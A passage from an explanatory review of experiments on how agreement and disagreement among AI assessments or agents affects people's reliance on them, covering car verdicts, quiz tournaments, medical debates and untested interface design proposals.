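Seeing the two assessments agree made people follow the verdict more, whether it was right or wrong. Out of 100 cars on which the assessments agreed, people who couldn't see the assessments accepted about 53 correct verdicts and caught about 9 wrong ones, while people who could see them accepted 60 correct verdicts and caught about 6 wrong ones. Their total of correct judgements rose by nearly four, but only because the AI was right more often than they were. With a less reliable AI, the same behaviour would have lowered the total.

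Seeing the assessments conflict had almost no effect, although the researchers had expected it to help people catch errors. They suggest that people may not have known what the conflict meant, since the display did not explain it. The main planned test was whether showing the separate assessments improved decisions overall, and its result was not statistically significant either. The evidence on agreement comes from a more detailed analysis of the same decisions and rests on only eight wrong verdicts for each kind of car.

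The participants may have been reasonable to trust agreement, which is often a good sign in everyday life. Nobody told them whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn that agreement was worthless here. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A debate among copies of one model gives viewers a similarly misleading impression of independent support.

### When agreement is a useful clue

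In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026), experienced quiz players relied heavily on agreement between AI agents and did well. The researchers ran two tournaments in which each team of up to three people drafted two AI teammates. On one kind of question, a team answered first, then saw both agents' answers, confidence and explanations before giving a final answer. They recorded 1,440 such decisions by 23 players.

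The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% after seeing the agents' answers. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Even if the teams had always picked the correct agent when either one was right, they would have scored only 77.6%.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons that teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between the agents for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and the agents' stated confidence for only 2.2%. Decisions based on agreement were right 100% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those based on confidence.

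That perfect score can't describe every case in which the agents agreed, because sometimes both gave the same wrong answer. In those cases, teams gave up more than 10% of their own correct answers, compared with 1.7% overall. Teams also gave too much weight to an agent that agreed with them. When a team began with a wrong answer and one agent gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Someone who had calculated 38 in the concert problem could make this mistake after seeing one agent answer 38 and the other 40.

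Agreement was probably more useful to these teams than to the car buyers partly because their questions had many possible answers. Suppose two independent agents are each right 60% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, the agents are right 69% of the time when they agree. With 20 equally likely wrong answers, that rises to about 98%, because the agents rarely make the same mistake.

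The quiz agents were also more independent, because different people had built them using models from several companies, and they answered without reading one another's responses. The players saw how the agents performed during the tournament and became better at choosing between them when the agents disagreed. However, Gor and colleagues only observed the teams and did not control what they saw, so the agents may have agreed most often on easier questions.

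In Nguyen and colleagues' medical experiment, unanimous answers were right less often after discussion than before it. Viewers could easily trust agreement after a debate too much if they respond to it as strongly as they do to agreement between separate answers. Seeing only the final answers gives them no reason to adjust.

### What designers could change

To stop agreement from persuading people more than it should, Lee and Lee suggest marking which agents share a model or a source, adding a short note when an agent changes its position, and waiting before showing people that the agents agree. They didn't test any of these, and neither did the other experiments described here.

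A label such as "all three agents run on the same model" would correct the false impression of independent support, but it might not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people counted dependent sources as independent confirmation even after researchers told them that only independent support should count. Such a label also doesn't show how much less the agreement is worth. A statement such as "unanimous answers on questions like this are wrong one time in six" would be easier to use, but the designer would first have to measure that rate.

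Notes on why an agent changed its answer would address people's suspicion of unexplained switches and make a debate easier to follow. But an agent's stated reason may not be what changed its answer, and a convincing note could make people trust a bad switch. In the car experiment, adding explanations to the verdicts raised the share of right verdicts that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help them reject wrong ones. In the quiz tournaments, by contrast, teams that saw explanations citing specific clues from the question abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Notes may therefore help most when they point to something the reader can check.

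Delaying the display of agreement would give people time to form their own view. Earlier experiments with a single AI system found that making people put in more effort before accepting its advice reduced overreliance, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. Participants in the group chats, the prediction tasks and the quiz tournaments answered before they saw the agents' responses, and agreement still influenced them. None of those experiments had a comparison group that saw the agreement first, so they can't show how much the delay helped.

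Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate assessments only when they conflict, as a warning, so that agreement can't persuade anyone. This is also untested, and long-term users might work out that no warning means agreement. Their results suggest the warning would need to explain what the conflict implies about the answer, because showing the conflict alone had no effect.

Lee and Lee also recommend that agents that agree give different kinds of reasons, such as figures from one and examples from another. This could make a consensus less monotonous and give people more to check. It could equally make a weak consensus more persuasive, because one model can easily write three different arguments for the same mistake.

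Researchers have tested the effect of dissent more directly than they have tested any of these proposals. People followed the majority less when they saw an adviser disagree, but they rejected good advice as well as bad. Showing each agent's opening answer beside its final one would let people see early disagreement after a debate has ended in consensus, and it might have the same mixed effect.
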